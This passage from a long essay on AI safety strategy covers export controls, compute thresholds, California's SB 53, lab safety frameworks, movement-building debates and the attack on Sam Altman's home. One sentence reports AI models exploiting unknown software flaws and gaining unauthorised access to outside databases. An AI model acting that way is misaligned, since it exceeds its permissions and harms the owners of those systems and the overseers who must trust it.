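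Expert groups can also overlook people who are poorly represented in them. Women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men in Seismic's poll, and a UN report found that occupations dominated by women were almost twice as likely to have a high potential for automation. Yet few women work in AI safety, particularly in technical jobs. Such a group could design an excellent test for biological weapons but fail to consider how automation affects office staff.

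### Whether campaigns are less elite-led

Small groups also design and pay for public campaigns, so campaigning doesn't automatically solve this problem. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political action committees, has reported raising more than $75 million and says the total is $140 million. Its backers are venture capitalists and AI executives, which is awkward for accelerationists who object to unaccountable elites. Andreessen has made the same complaint about the other side, calling its warnings "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money".

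The campaigns against the labs have much less money, but they also start with a few organisers. In March 2026 between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them men and nearly all of them white, protested outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. The organiser, Michaël Trazzi, had been a fellow in an eight-week programme that trains online creators to talk about AI safety. ControlAI's best-known success came when its small professional staff briefed and persuaded British lawmakers, who are themselves an elite.

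Still, a protest or a video is public, so people who dislike it can ignore it, answer it or organise against it. When a researcher privately advises an official to leave extinction out of a speech, the audience never learns that there was anything to dispute. Researchers could remove much of this difference by publishing their advice and naming its funders, without having to join a protest.

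## Strategy research that became policy

Muehlhauser's best factual reply to the charge is that people working "mostly behind-the-scenes for years" produced most of the concrete progress, including chip export controls, company safety policies and government AI safety institutes. If he is right, critics who see papers but no protests have overlooked a lot of action.

Working behind the scenes includes drafting laws, briefing officials and taking government jobs, so these successes aren't necessarily evidence in favour of research. Muehlhauser's foundation also paid for some of the work, so he is partly judging his own grants. He concedes that writings about AI risk had influenced many of these people years earlier, and that the greatest barrier to further progress is a lack of political will. To assess his reply, we need to know what the research contributed, who took it into government,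 and what governments would have done without it.

### Chips and the export controls of 2022

A government can limit who trains the largest AI models by restricting advanced chips or the machines used to make them. The chips are physical objects that very few companies can make, and even fewer companies can build the machines. Software and researchers are harder to restrict, because anyone can copy software and researchers can move abroad.

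Between 2019 and 2021 Saif Khan, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), turned this observation into policy advice. He and his colleagues studied each stage of the chip supply chain and found that companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands dominated the supply of the most important equipment. Khan recommended that the three countries jointly restrict sales of this equipment to China. Muehlhauser's foundation helped launch CSET in 2019. In 2020 Muehlhauser cited the center as an example of funding for better-informed advice to governments, especially on technology competition between great powers.

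CSET's research reached the government through people who took jobs there. In early 2021 CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, took a senior post on technology and national security in the Biden White House. Tarun Chhabra, another CSET researcher, ran the technology team at the National Security Council, where Khan later worked. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded a set processing speed and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. It also restricted the equipment for making advanced chips and stopped Americans from helping Chinese factories make such chips.

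The United States would probably have imposed some export controls without this research. In 2019 American officials pressed the Dutch government to block the sale of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and in 2020 they cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made with American technology. The Commerce Department justified the 2022 rule mainly by citing China's military use of advanced computing and its human rights abuses, concerns that don't depend on a theory of AI catastrophe. The White House may even have hired CSET's researchers because it already wanted such controls. The research more likely affected the design of the rule, by showing which machines China couldn't easily replace and which allies had to cooperate.

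It is less clear that the controls made an AI catastrophe less likely. They may have slowed developers whom the United States can't supervise, or convinced both countries that they are in a race. Muehlhauser calls the controls only "arguably" progress.

The controls have also needed repeated revision. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reduced the connection speed of its A100 chip from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the slower version in China as the A800. The Commerce Department closed that loophole in October 2023 by dropping the connection-speed test. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much better chip than the A100, to approved Chinese customers.

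### The training thresholds

Training a model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts. Models trained with larger totals have generally been more capable. Governance researchers therefore suggested using the total to decide which models a law should cover.

In July 2023 Markus Anderljung of GovAI and more than 20 co-authors, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published a proposal for regulating frontier models. They gave 10^26 operations used in training as an example of a possible threshold. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same number three months later. Ben Buchanan, who had also worked at CSET, was by then advising the White House on AI. European negotiators settled on 10^25 that December. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of the time, at about 2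 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold but below the American one.

| Rule | Line | Main duties above the line | Can officials cover a model below it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | Tell the government about training plans and safety tests | The Commerce Department could redefine the line, until the order ended |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Yes, the European Commission can designate one |
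| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26, plus annual revenue above $500 million for most duties | Publish a safety framework and risk summaries, report critical incidents | No, the Legislature would have to change the law |

The first of these rules lasted less than 15 months, because Trump scrapped Biden's order on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026). But California's lawmakers reused the number.

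Even if nobody had written about computing power, lawmakers would have needed a way to separate a few large developers from thousands of small ones. They might have used revenue or numbers of users, as the EU did when it regulated online platforms, but either would have missed a dangerous model that its developer hadn't yet released. So the research made a real difference to what the laws measure, although the exact computing thresholds had little science behind them. It made much less difference to whether there would be laws.

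### Company safety policies as law

METR's main contribution to responsible scaling policies was a conditional promise. A company names the abilities that would worry it, tests its models for them, and says which safeguards it must have before it goes further. People who disagree about how dangerous present models are can still agree on what a company should do if a model turns out to have a particular ability. METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed this in September 2023, the same month that Anthropic adopted the first such policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own versions within nine months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments they would each publish one.

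The EU then gave these policies legal weight. The AI Act requires developers above its threshold to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. A code of practice published in July 2025 supplies that detail. A developer writes a safety framework, defines levels of risk and says what it will do at each. Independent experts led the drafting, and Anderljung was one of the vice-chairs. Companies don't have to sign the code, but signing is the simplest way to show that they are obeying the Act, which is binding.

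The text of California's law shows its link to METR's idea. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which AGORA reproduces, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe the thresholds for deciding whether a model has dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow from the results, and the review before the company releases the model or uses it extensively internally. The Legislature also noted that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that some of their reporting was inconsistent.

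Several groups helped turn the idea into law. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June. SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and three advocacy groups sponsored it: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Because advocates backed the bill and the experts wrote their report after a very public fight over SB 1047, this is a poor example of research succeeding without advocates or behind the scenes.

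The committee's analysis also bears on the charge that researchers weaken rules to suit the labs. Lawmakers did much of the weakening of SB 53 themselves, after the experts had finished their work. They narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removing independent audits that would have started in 2030. Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it or demanded changes.

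Labs would probably have published some kind of safety statement after 2023 anyway, since governments were asking for them. But those statements might well have been vaguer, and a law that makes a company keep its own promises is only useful if the promises are specific. The results so far are uneven. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scored 21 laws, company policies and declarations on how well they dealt with 29 kinds of risk, from zero (the document ignored the risk) to three (it had specific provisions and some way of enforcing them). The average was 0.64. On keeping AI systems under control, Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 and the EU AI Act 1.3, but no company policy scored a three on any risk, because none had outside enforcement.

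These scores explain why someone would want to turn company policies into law, though they are one person's reading and don't measure whether a policy works. SB 53 adds some of the missing enforcement by letting the state attorney general sue a large developer that breaks its own framework. But a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company that meets the $500 million test. The company can also rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This means a lab could drop a promise to stop training in dangerous circumstances, as Calvin says Anthropic did, and would only have to explain why.

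Even so, SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out the law. Its contributor notes show that one contributor now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Two have moved to Coefficient Giving, one has moved to Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. The move to the state office is the sort of quiet influence that Muehlhauser has in mind, and the moves to Anthropic and OpenAI are what critics of the field's ties to the labs would expect.

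### Testers and auditors

In 2020 Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors wrote that outsiders needed ways to check developers' claims about their systems, and recommended work on third-party audits. A year later Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do. Britain created the first AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced one the same week. Researchers again moved into government to run them. Jade Leung, a co-founder of GovAI, became the British institute's chief technology officer. Paul Christiano, who had founded the research centre from which METR grew, led safety work at the American one.

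Public alarm probably mattered more here than in the case of chips. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and well-known scientists and executives publicly warned about AI the following spring. Ian Hogarth, the investor whom the British government chose to lead the taskforce that became its institute, had just published a newspaper essay calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". The earlier papers, and the researchers ready to be hired, help explain why Britain responded to the alarm with a laboratory for testing models rather than an advisory panel or a speech.

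Both institutes have outlasted the governments that created them, though each dropped "safety" from its name in 2025. Neither can force a company to hand over an unreleased model.

The Trump administration has kept to voluntary arrangements. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), a June 2026 order asked for a month's access to advanced models before their release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. In September, a group of policy advocates sent the president a *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), urging him to publish the confidential framework for these reviews.

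On 29 September the White House announced another set of voluntary commitments, the Accord on Super Intelligence. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The task force that carries out the accord adopted its charter in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

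The accord originally had no deadlines. In December its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

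This revives, for the whole country, the audits that California's lawmakers had removed, and starts them three years earlier than California would have. But California's audits would have been compulsory. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could hire one on 31 December, receive no findings for a year and still have kept its word.

The accord is harder to trace to a paper than SB 53 is. Ziosi and colleagues describe how, in the year after SB 53 passed, AI models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The June order was mainly about cybersecurity. Incidents like these would have pushed any government to act. The labs were also moving in this direction themselves, as Anthropic's embedded evaluators show. Earlier research did create a supply of people who know how to examine a frontier model.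 Without them, a promise to hire an auditor within weeks would be hard to keep.

### Orphaned policies

These examples are all successes, so they make research look more productive than it is. Green-Lowe wanted people to look at the failures too. He listed eleven policies he called "orphaned", meaning that nobody was developing them further and showing them to people who could adopt them.

One orphaned proposal is the windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to share most of any enormous profits with the rest of humanity. GovAI published it in 2020 and suggested what share a company should give away at each level of profit. Five years later, according to Green-Lowe, nobody had drafted the clause for a company's charter or asked a company to add it. Another is a government waiver that would let rival labs meet to agree on safety standards without fear of prosecution under competition law.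 Researchers suggested it in 2021, but Green-Lowe knew of no draft letter for the responsible official to sign.

These two examples support him well, since a competent lawyer could write a first draft of either in days. Other policies on his list need more research, of a very practical kind, before they need an advocate, because a lobbyist can't give officials answers that nobody has. His own organisation wanted AI developers to carry insurance, but never worked out how much cover the law should require, how large the deductible could be or which harms the policy should exclude. He also wanted the government to monitor large collections of chips, and complained that he knew of no concrete estimates of what the necessary hardware would cost or how long it would take to develop.

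Drafting a bill can itself be a way of finding things out. When the Center for AI Policy showed people its model bill, they often asked which department should run the proposed new office. The Center learned from staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology that the institute was not a regulator and did not want to enforce AI safety rules. The Center eventually decided that the Commerce Department needed a new regulatory office, which Senator Mitt Romney also proposed in December 2024. Green-Lowe says nobody would have learned the institute's preferences from a review of academic papers.

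Legal limits on lobbying are a weaker excuse for vagueness than researchers may think. American charities can publish research that takes a clear position if they present the relevant facts fairly. In Green-Lowe's example, a charity could say that banning the A100 chip while allowing the A800 was ineffective, because that is a technical conclusion.

Green-Lowe also overstated the failure. In 2025 he wrote that the field was on track for "essentially zero policy change", but Newsom signed SB 53 that September. Still, the history of that law supports his main point. The chip controls, the institutes and SB 53 all had people inside government, or sponsors outside it, whose job was to get them adopted. The windfall clause had a good paper but nobody doing that job. Muehlhauser's quiet workers and Green-Lowe's advocates often do similar work, and both accounts give reason to criticize researchers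 who publish a proposal and assume that someone else will get it adopted.

### Frontier models below the line

The training thresholds now have a serious problem. In December 2026, alongside Kaplan's article on perplexity, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that much of the recent improvement had come from better algorithms and not only from more computing power, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

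California's lawmakers had assumed that frontier models were generally the ones that took the most computing power. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the reason in September 2025, writing that AI progress "owes mostly to 'scaling'". The next month, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) warned that more efficient methods could produce riskier models below the law's computing-power threshold.

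SB 53 counts the computing power that a developer uses to refine a model after its first training run. Anthropic's figure also includes it, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so the gap isn't due to a different way of counting, and most of the year's Claude models do fall below California's line.

SB 53 probably covers Anthropic. The law applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, thought the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, might exceed that threshold. But the law's main duties apply only to models above the threshold.

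Suppose a large company trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a year later uses better methods to train a more capable one with 6 × 10^25. If the older model causes a critical safety incident, the company must report it to the state within 15 days. If the newer and more dangerous model causes the same incident, the company is "encouraged, but not required" to report it. The company also doesn't have to publish a risk summary when it releases the newer model. A rival that had trained only models like the newer one would have no duties under the law. Both models would be above Europe's compute threshold.

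McCandlish says that relying on 10^26 alone has already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25, which he expects would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Anthropic deserves some credit for proposing a rule that would cover more of its own models, though the lower threshold would also cover smaller companies.

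David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, made that objection to a federal version of the idea. He warned that the lower threshold could burden smaller developers and help the richest labs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). California already avoids much of this problem by applying its heavier duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers above the compute threshold have to publish basic information about each new model and report critical incidents.

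Lowering the threshold would help only for a while. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 in 2026, which is below even the European threshold. At that rate, lowering a threshold by a factor of ten would make up for about two years of progress. McCandlish wants regulators to also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Those are better measures of danger, but a developer can't know a model's abilities for certain before training it, and officials would have to trust or repeat the developer's tests.

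The EU can respond more easily than California because the European Commission can change its threshold or designate a particular model. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. Lawmakers replaced that power with an annual review by the Department of Technology, whose first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department has to consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is above the threshold, which is difficult because labs usually keep their totals secret. Even if the department recommends a lower threshold, the current one will stay in place until the Legislature passes another law.

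A pause treaty would face the same problem on a larger scale. Inspectors could most easily enforce a limit on training if dangerous models needed huge, conspicuous data centres. backslashN called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power, and another commenter thought any pause would be shorter because secret projects would be easier. Nesov, who was less pessimistic, guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 had taken about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods were roughly three times as efficient, so an equally capable model would still need about 10^26. If he is right, inspectors could still watch for training runs of that size, but each further improvement in efficiency would shrink the data centres they had to find.

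## Whether premature public action does lasting harm

California's training threshold went out of date within about a year of becoming law. A mass campaign built around a number like that might find it even harder to change course than a legislature does. This is one of the reasons that defenders of caution give for studying a proposal before going public with it. Their argument has four premises:

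1. Research that fails usually wastes only the researchers' time and the funder's money.
2. Public action that fails can leave things worse than if nobody had acted.
3. Some of that damage lasts.
4. People who wait can still act later.

If all of these are true, anyone who is unsure whether a campaign would do more good than harm should hold off. How long people can safely wait depends mostly on how soon AI becomes dangerous, and the forecasts of November 2026 have made long delays much harder to defend. Whether the other premises are true depends on what goes wrong when a campaign fails.

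### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht published *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025, two weeks before Soares and Yudkowsky's book on extinction came out. He thought donors and activists were about to build a popular movement for AI safety and that it would probably do more harm than good.

A movement needs a demand that its members can repeat for years. Leicht says AI safety can't supply one, because the most useful policy changes whenever the technology does. The best policy depends, for example, on how good Chinese models are, and on whether companies use their computing power mainly to train a model or to let it work for longer on each question. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a training threshold of 10^25 operations, he thinks its demand would have been unworkable by 2025. Its leaders would then have had to ask members to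 give up the cause they had joined for. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether road deaths are falling, but AI safety campaigners couldn't point to a visible fall in the risk of extinction.

California's experience supports the general point, but Leicht chose a poor example. The EU uses a threshold of 10^25 today, and Anthropic wants American lawmakers to adopt it. Pause advocates also have a demand simpler than any number, which is to stop until someone can show that it's safe to continue. Leicht mentions the campaign for Britain to leave the EU, which united people with very different motives behind a single policy. But Parliament then spent years arguing about what leaving meant, and a movement that won a vote for "a pause" could have the same trouble.

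He also expects other causes to take over the movement. Complicated arguments about losing control of AI don't draw crowds, so organisers will recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. Those worries are more popular, and politicians preparing for the 2028 election will want to use them. A legislator could then please the movement with a law that does nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

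Some campaigners accept this risk. John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction, told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Extinction came last among the public's concerns in Seismic's poll, so without allies campaigners might never get it into a bill. Their choice of allies matters a good deal. A moratorium on new data centres would slow the training of large models whatever its supporters' reasons, whereas a law on chatbots for children probably wouldn't.

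Leicht also worries about the public support that already exists. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a larger bill. Leicht thinks the opposition to the ban impressed the senators because it was so obviously genuine, and came partly from the populist right, including Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. If AI safety donors had spent the previous year setting up groups on the right, the ban's supporters could have dismissed the opposition as manufactured. He says senior officials already dismiss advice they can trace to the big safety funders.

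PauseAI did campaign against the ban. Leicht says this did no damage only because its contribution was tiny compared with Bannon's. He may be right, but in that case the vote shows only that a little organising is harmless, and the effect of a larger campaign remains untested.

Leicht also worries that moderates will be blamed for what radicals do. Most people have never heard of the field's think tanks, so a protest that goes wrong could become the main thing they know about AI safety. Shared donors would make it easier for opponents to treat moderates and radicals as one group. Leicht recalls how much the field suffered over Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive and donor convicted of fraud. But Bankman-Fried gave much of his money to research and quiet political work, so a field that avoids protests can still have a damaging scandal.

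Leicht would still like to see some organising, by narrow groups that can honestly claim to speak for particular people, such as artists or workers. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned on AI-generated images of child abuse.

### Ngo on the culture of research

Richard Ngo worries about how campaigning affects researchers. While working at OpenAI, he contrasted two ways the AI safety community might develop, admitting that he had exaggerated both. In one, people are fascinated by the technical problem and make progress on it. In the other, activism makes them gloomy and preoccupied with purity, so some hesitate to pay for ChatGPT because it feels like contributing to the danger.

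Ngo feared that such a community would turn against its own most productive research. Some environmentalists oppose nuclear energy or carbon capture because these might make people feel better without solving the "real problem", and he thought he already saw something similar in AI safety. He also believed people do better research when they enjoy it.

One reader pointed out that the story works just as well in reverse. Cheerful researchers could make steady progress and still be too late, while campaigners build a coalition like the environmental movement, which helped move hundreds of billions of dollars into clean technology. Ngo agreed that climate activists had done this well, but thought safety research would be much harder to speed up because progress is harder to measure, funding is less of a constraint, and the problem changes much faster.

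Another reader asked Ngo to disclose his employer prominently, and recalled becoming much fonder of advertising after joining Google and more cynical about it after leaving. Labs influence their employees' opinions too, as Daniel Kokotajlo found at OpenAI. Anyone who wants to protect researchers' judgement from social pressure therefore has to worry about labs as well as campaigners. Ngo didn't ask anyone to stop campaigning, and said he too would like AI development to go more slowly. He wanted campaigners to think about their effect on the community, which they could limit by working in separate organisations from researchers.

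### The unilateralist's curse

A field can act too soon even if everyone in it is careful and well-meaning, because it takes only one person to act. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have released them in the mid-nineteenth century. A landowner called Thomas Austin did, and reportedly said in 1859 that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They went on to destroy huge areas of farmland.

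Suppose that ten groups could each do something that would in fact be harmful, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it to be good. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten get it right is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 35 per cent. There is therefore a 65 per cent chance that at least one group goes ahead. For N groups that each have a chance p of making the mistake, the formula is

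Chance that someone acts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Even if none of the groups is selfish or reckless, the most optimistic one decides for everyone, and the more groups there are, the more likely that group is to be badly wrong.

The opposite problem arises when any one group can block something good. If ten countries must all ratify a useful treaty, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one refuses. The United Nations Security Council has this problem, because any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution.

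Most decisions fall between these extremes. The table uses the same ten groups and 10 per cent chance of error, but varies how many groups must approve before anyone acts.

| Groups that must approve | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a good act is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | Almost zero |
| 3 | 7% | Almost zero |
| 6 | Almost zero | 0.2% |
| 8 | Almost zero | 7% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 65% |

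A group that fears the curse doesn't need everyone's permission, since in the table the agreement of two others removes most of the danger. Their agreement would help less in practice, and that of two friends may add very little, because people in AI safety read the same essays and know one another, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Groups can share their evidence, vote or defer to an existing institution. If they can't communicate, each can ask what it would mean if everyone else had considered the same act and decided against it. They sum up one version as "comply in action, defy in thought".

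The unilateralist's curse applies to some parts of a public campaign much better than to others. A single group can embarrass the whole field, or convince a senator that people who talk about extinction are cranks. But it can't pass a law alone, because the legislature or the governor or president can stop the bill. An international pause is nearly the opposite of the curse, since one major power could spoil it. Pause advocates can also apply the argument to the labs. If several companies are each able to build superintelligence, the one that most underestimates the danger may decide for everybody, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to the companies.

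Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and lost funding already suppress most useful dissent. On this view, people who want others to hold back should name a specific harm rather than appeal to a general rule. Holly Elmore's experience suggests that dissent is indeed penalised in AI safety. A commenter on the reply proposed a sensible compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which would leave people free to disagree in public but ask them to consult others before doing something those others will have to answer for.

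### What followed the veto of SB 1047

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, is a good test of whether a failed attempt does lasting harm. The bill was stricter than Soares thought, since he took it to ask for little more than annual reports. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that it would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Companies would also have had to be able to shut their models down and to give their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

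The technology industry lobbied hard against the bill, partly because it would have set a national standard in practice. The Hill reported that several prominent California Democrats in Congress also objected. Leicht feared that, because even California had rejected a fairly modest bill, politicians elsewhere might conclude that the case for safety laws was weak.

The defeat of SB 1047 hasn't done this kind of lasting harm. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He had experts study the question, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it after giving SB 1047 more cautious support, and Meta called it a positive step, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Similar frameworks followed in New York and Illinois.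 The loss also didn't ruin the reputation of Encode, the group that Leicht admires. Encode had sponsored SB 1047, and it then helped lead a coalition of more than 20 organisations in support of SB 53.

A year after SB 1047 failed, California passed a weaker law, SB 53. It dropped the power to shut models down, and Brookings notes that much of it writes into law what large companies already say they do. A defender of caution could argue that the industry learned from SB 1047 to fight regulation, and that a more patient campaign would have won more. An activist could answer that SB 1047 made SB 53 look reasonable.

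When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he complained that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Anthropic's training figures have since shown that this was a real weakness in the bill. But he later signed SB 53, whose main duties also apply only to models above a high computing threshold. His objection to thresholds therefore can't have been decisive, and the burden on companies probably mattered more. If so, another year of research on which models to cover wouldn't have saved SB 1047, though an earlier compromise with the companies might have.

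### Party politics

A lasting split between the parties would do more damage than a veto, because one party might then oppose AI safety laws regardless of their content. There are some signs of a split. When Newsom signed SB 53, the Trump administration and key Republicans wanted a pause on state AI laws, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). Yet almost every Republican senator had voted against a ban on such laws less than three months earlier. Republicans seem to be as divided among themselves as they are from Democrats.

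Campaigners could still worsen polarisation by their choice of allies. In February 2026 Soares and Yudkowsky met Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, at MIRI's offices. If Sanders becomes the best-known politician warning about superintelligence, some Republicans may dismiss the warning because it comes from him. Green-Lowe considers polarisation a real but manageable danger. He advises advocates to insist on sponsors from both parties for any bill they endorse, and to employ people from both parties who can spot politically slanted wording.

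Quiet work has the same problem. Researchers helped shape Biden's executive order on AI without a mass movement behind them, and Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office. AI safety's reputation had also suffered before the field had many protesters. A former Biden official quoted in Transformer said that Silicon Valley places effective altruists just to the right of Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil".

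### Radical flanks and the attack on Altman's home

Sociologists call the more extreme wing of a movement its "radical flank", and have studied whether it helps or hurts the moderates. In experiments that Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published in 2022, people supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, because the moderates looked less radical by comparison. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared large non-violent campaigns with and without an armed group fighting for the same cause. They found no consistent direct effect on success, but some evidence that armed groups reduced participation in the peaceful campaign.

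Leicht accepts that a radical flank can help moderates, but only if the public can tell the two apart. He doubts the public could do that in AI safety, especially if the same donors funded both.

At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, setting a gate alight but injuring nobody. Less than an hour later, a 20-year-old from Texas allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, Associated Press, 2026) reports that police found a document on him about "our impending extinction". He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, according to *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI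 CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026).

Transformer and several news organisations linked the suspect to PauseAI's online forum. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI confirmed that he had joined its public server about two years earlier and had posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one that they found ambiguous. PauseAI said he had no role in the group and had attended none of its events, and that it "unequivocally condemns this attack". According to Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, Stop AI, a separate group that holds protests at labs, said in a post on X that the suspect had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and had stopped posting after being told it would.

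Some of what Leicht predicted then happened. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, introduced the two groups to Fortune's readers together because the attack had raised questions about both. Elmore had expelled Stop AI's founders from PauseAI because they wanted to protest illegally, but she still had to answer for the attack while preparing a peaceful demonstration in Washington. She said she felt "really smeared". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against treating such different groups as one. He thought ignoring peaceful critics could itself breed resentment and, at the margins, violence.

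PauseAI defends itself along the same lines as Lubrano, arguing that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Transformer supports this by pointing out that decades of dire climate warnings haven't led to a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. But the suspect had found two organisations that rejected violence, and if the charges are true, neither changed his mind. A quieter PauseAI might not have changed his mind either, because he could have learned about extinction from bestselling books or the heads of AI companies.

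The attack doesn't seem to have done the lasting damage to policy that defenders of caution would expect. Within eight months, six large companies had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors. Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford, told Duffy at the time that the movement as a whole was gaining "visibility and leverage", even as people condemned its radical fringe. Nobody can say whether the government would have gone further without the attack, and a death could have changed the politics completely. Disruptive protest has continued. In August, police arrested protesters at OpenAI's Washington office, which 13 students had occupied for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

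Moderates can make the distinction clearer by acting quickly. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, had employed Sherman for little more than two weeks when recordings emerged of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the race was to burn the labs down. The Center parted ways with him and publicly rejected the remark, which Sherman said he regretted. It has continued its work despite some embarrassment.

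### What waiting would avoid

Green-Lowe disputes the idea that early campaigns create opposition that patience would have avoided. He argues that opponents would attack a bill whenever it appeared, and that the bill seems to cause the opposition only because the attacks come after it is introduced. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI safety. A bill takes months to become law, while a public relations firm needs only weeks to organise a campaign against it. He adds that if people warned of catastrophe for years without proposing a law, listeners would start to doubt that they meant it.

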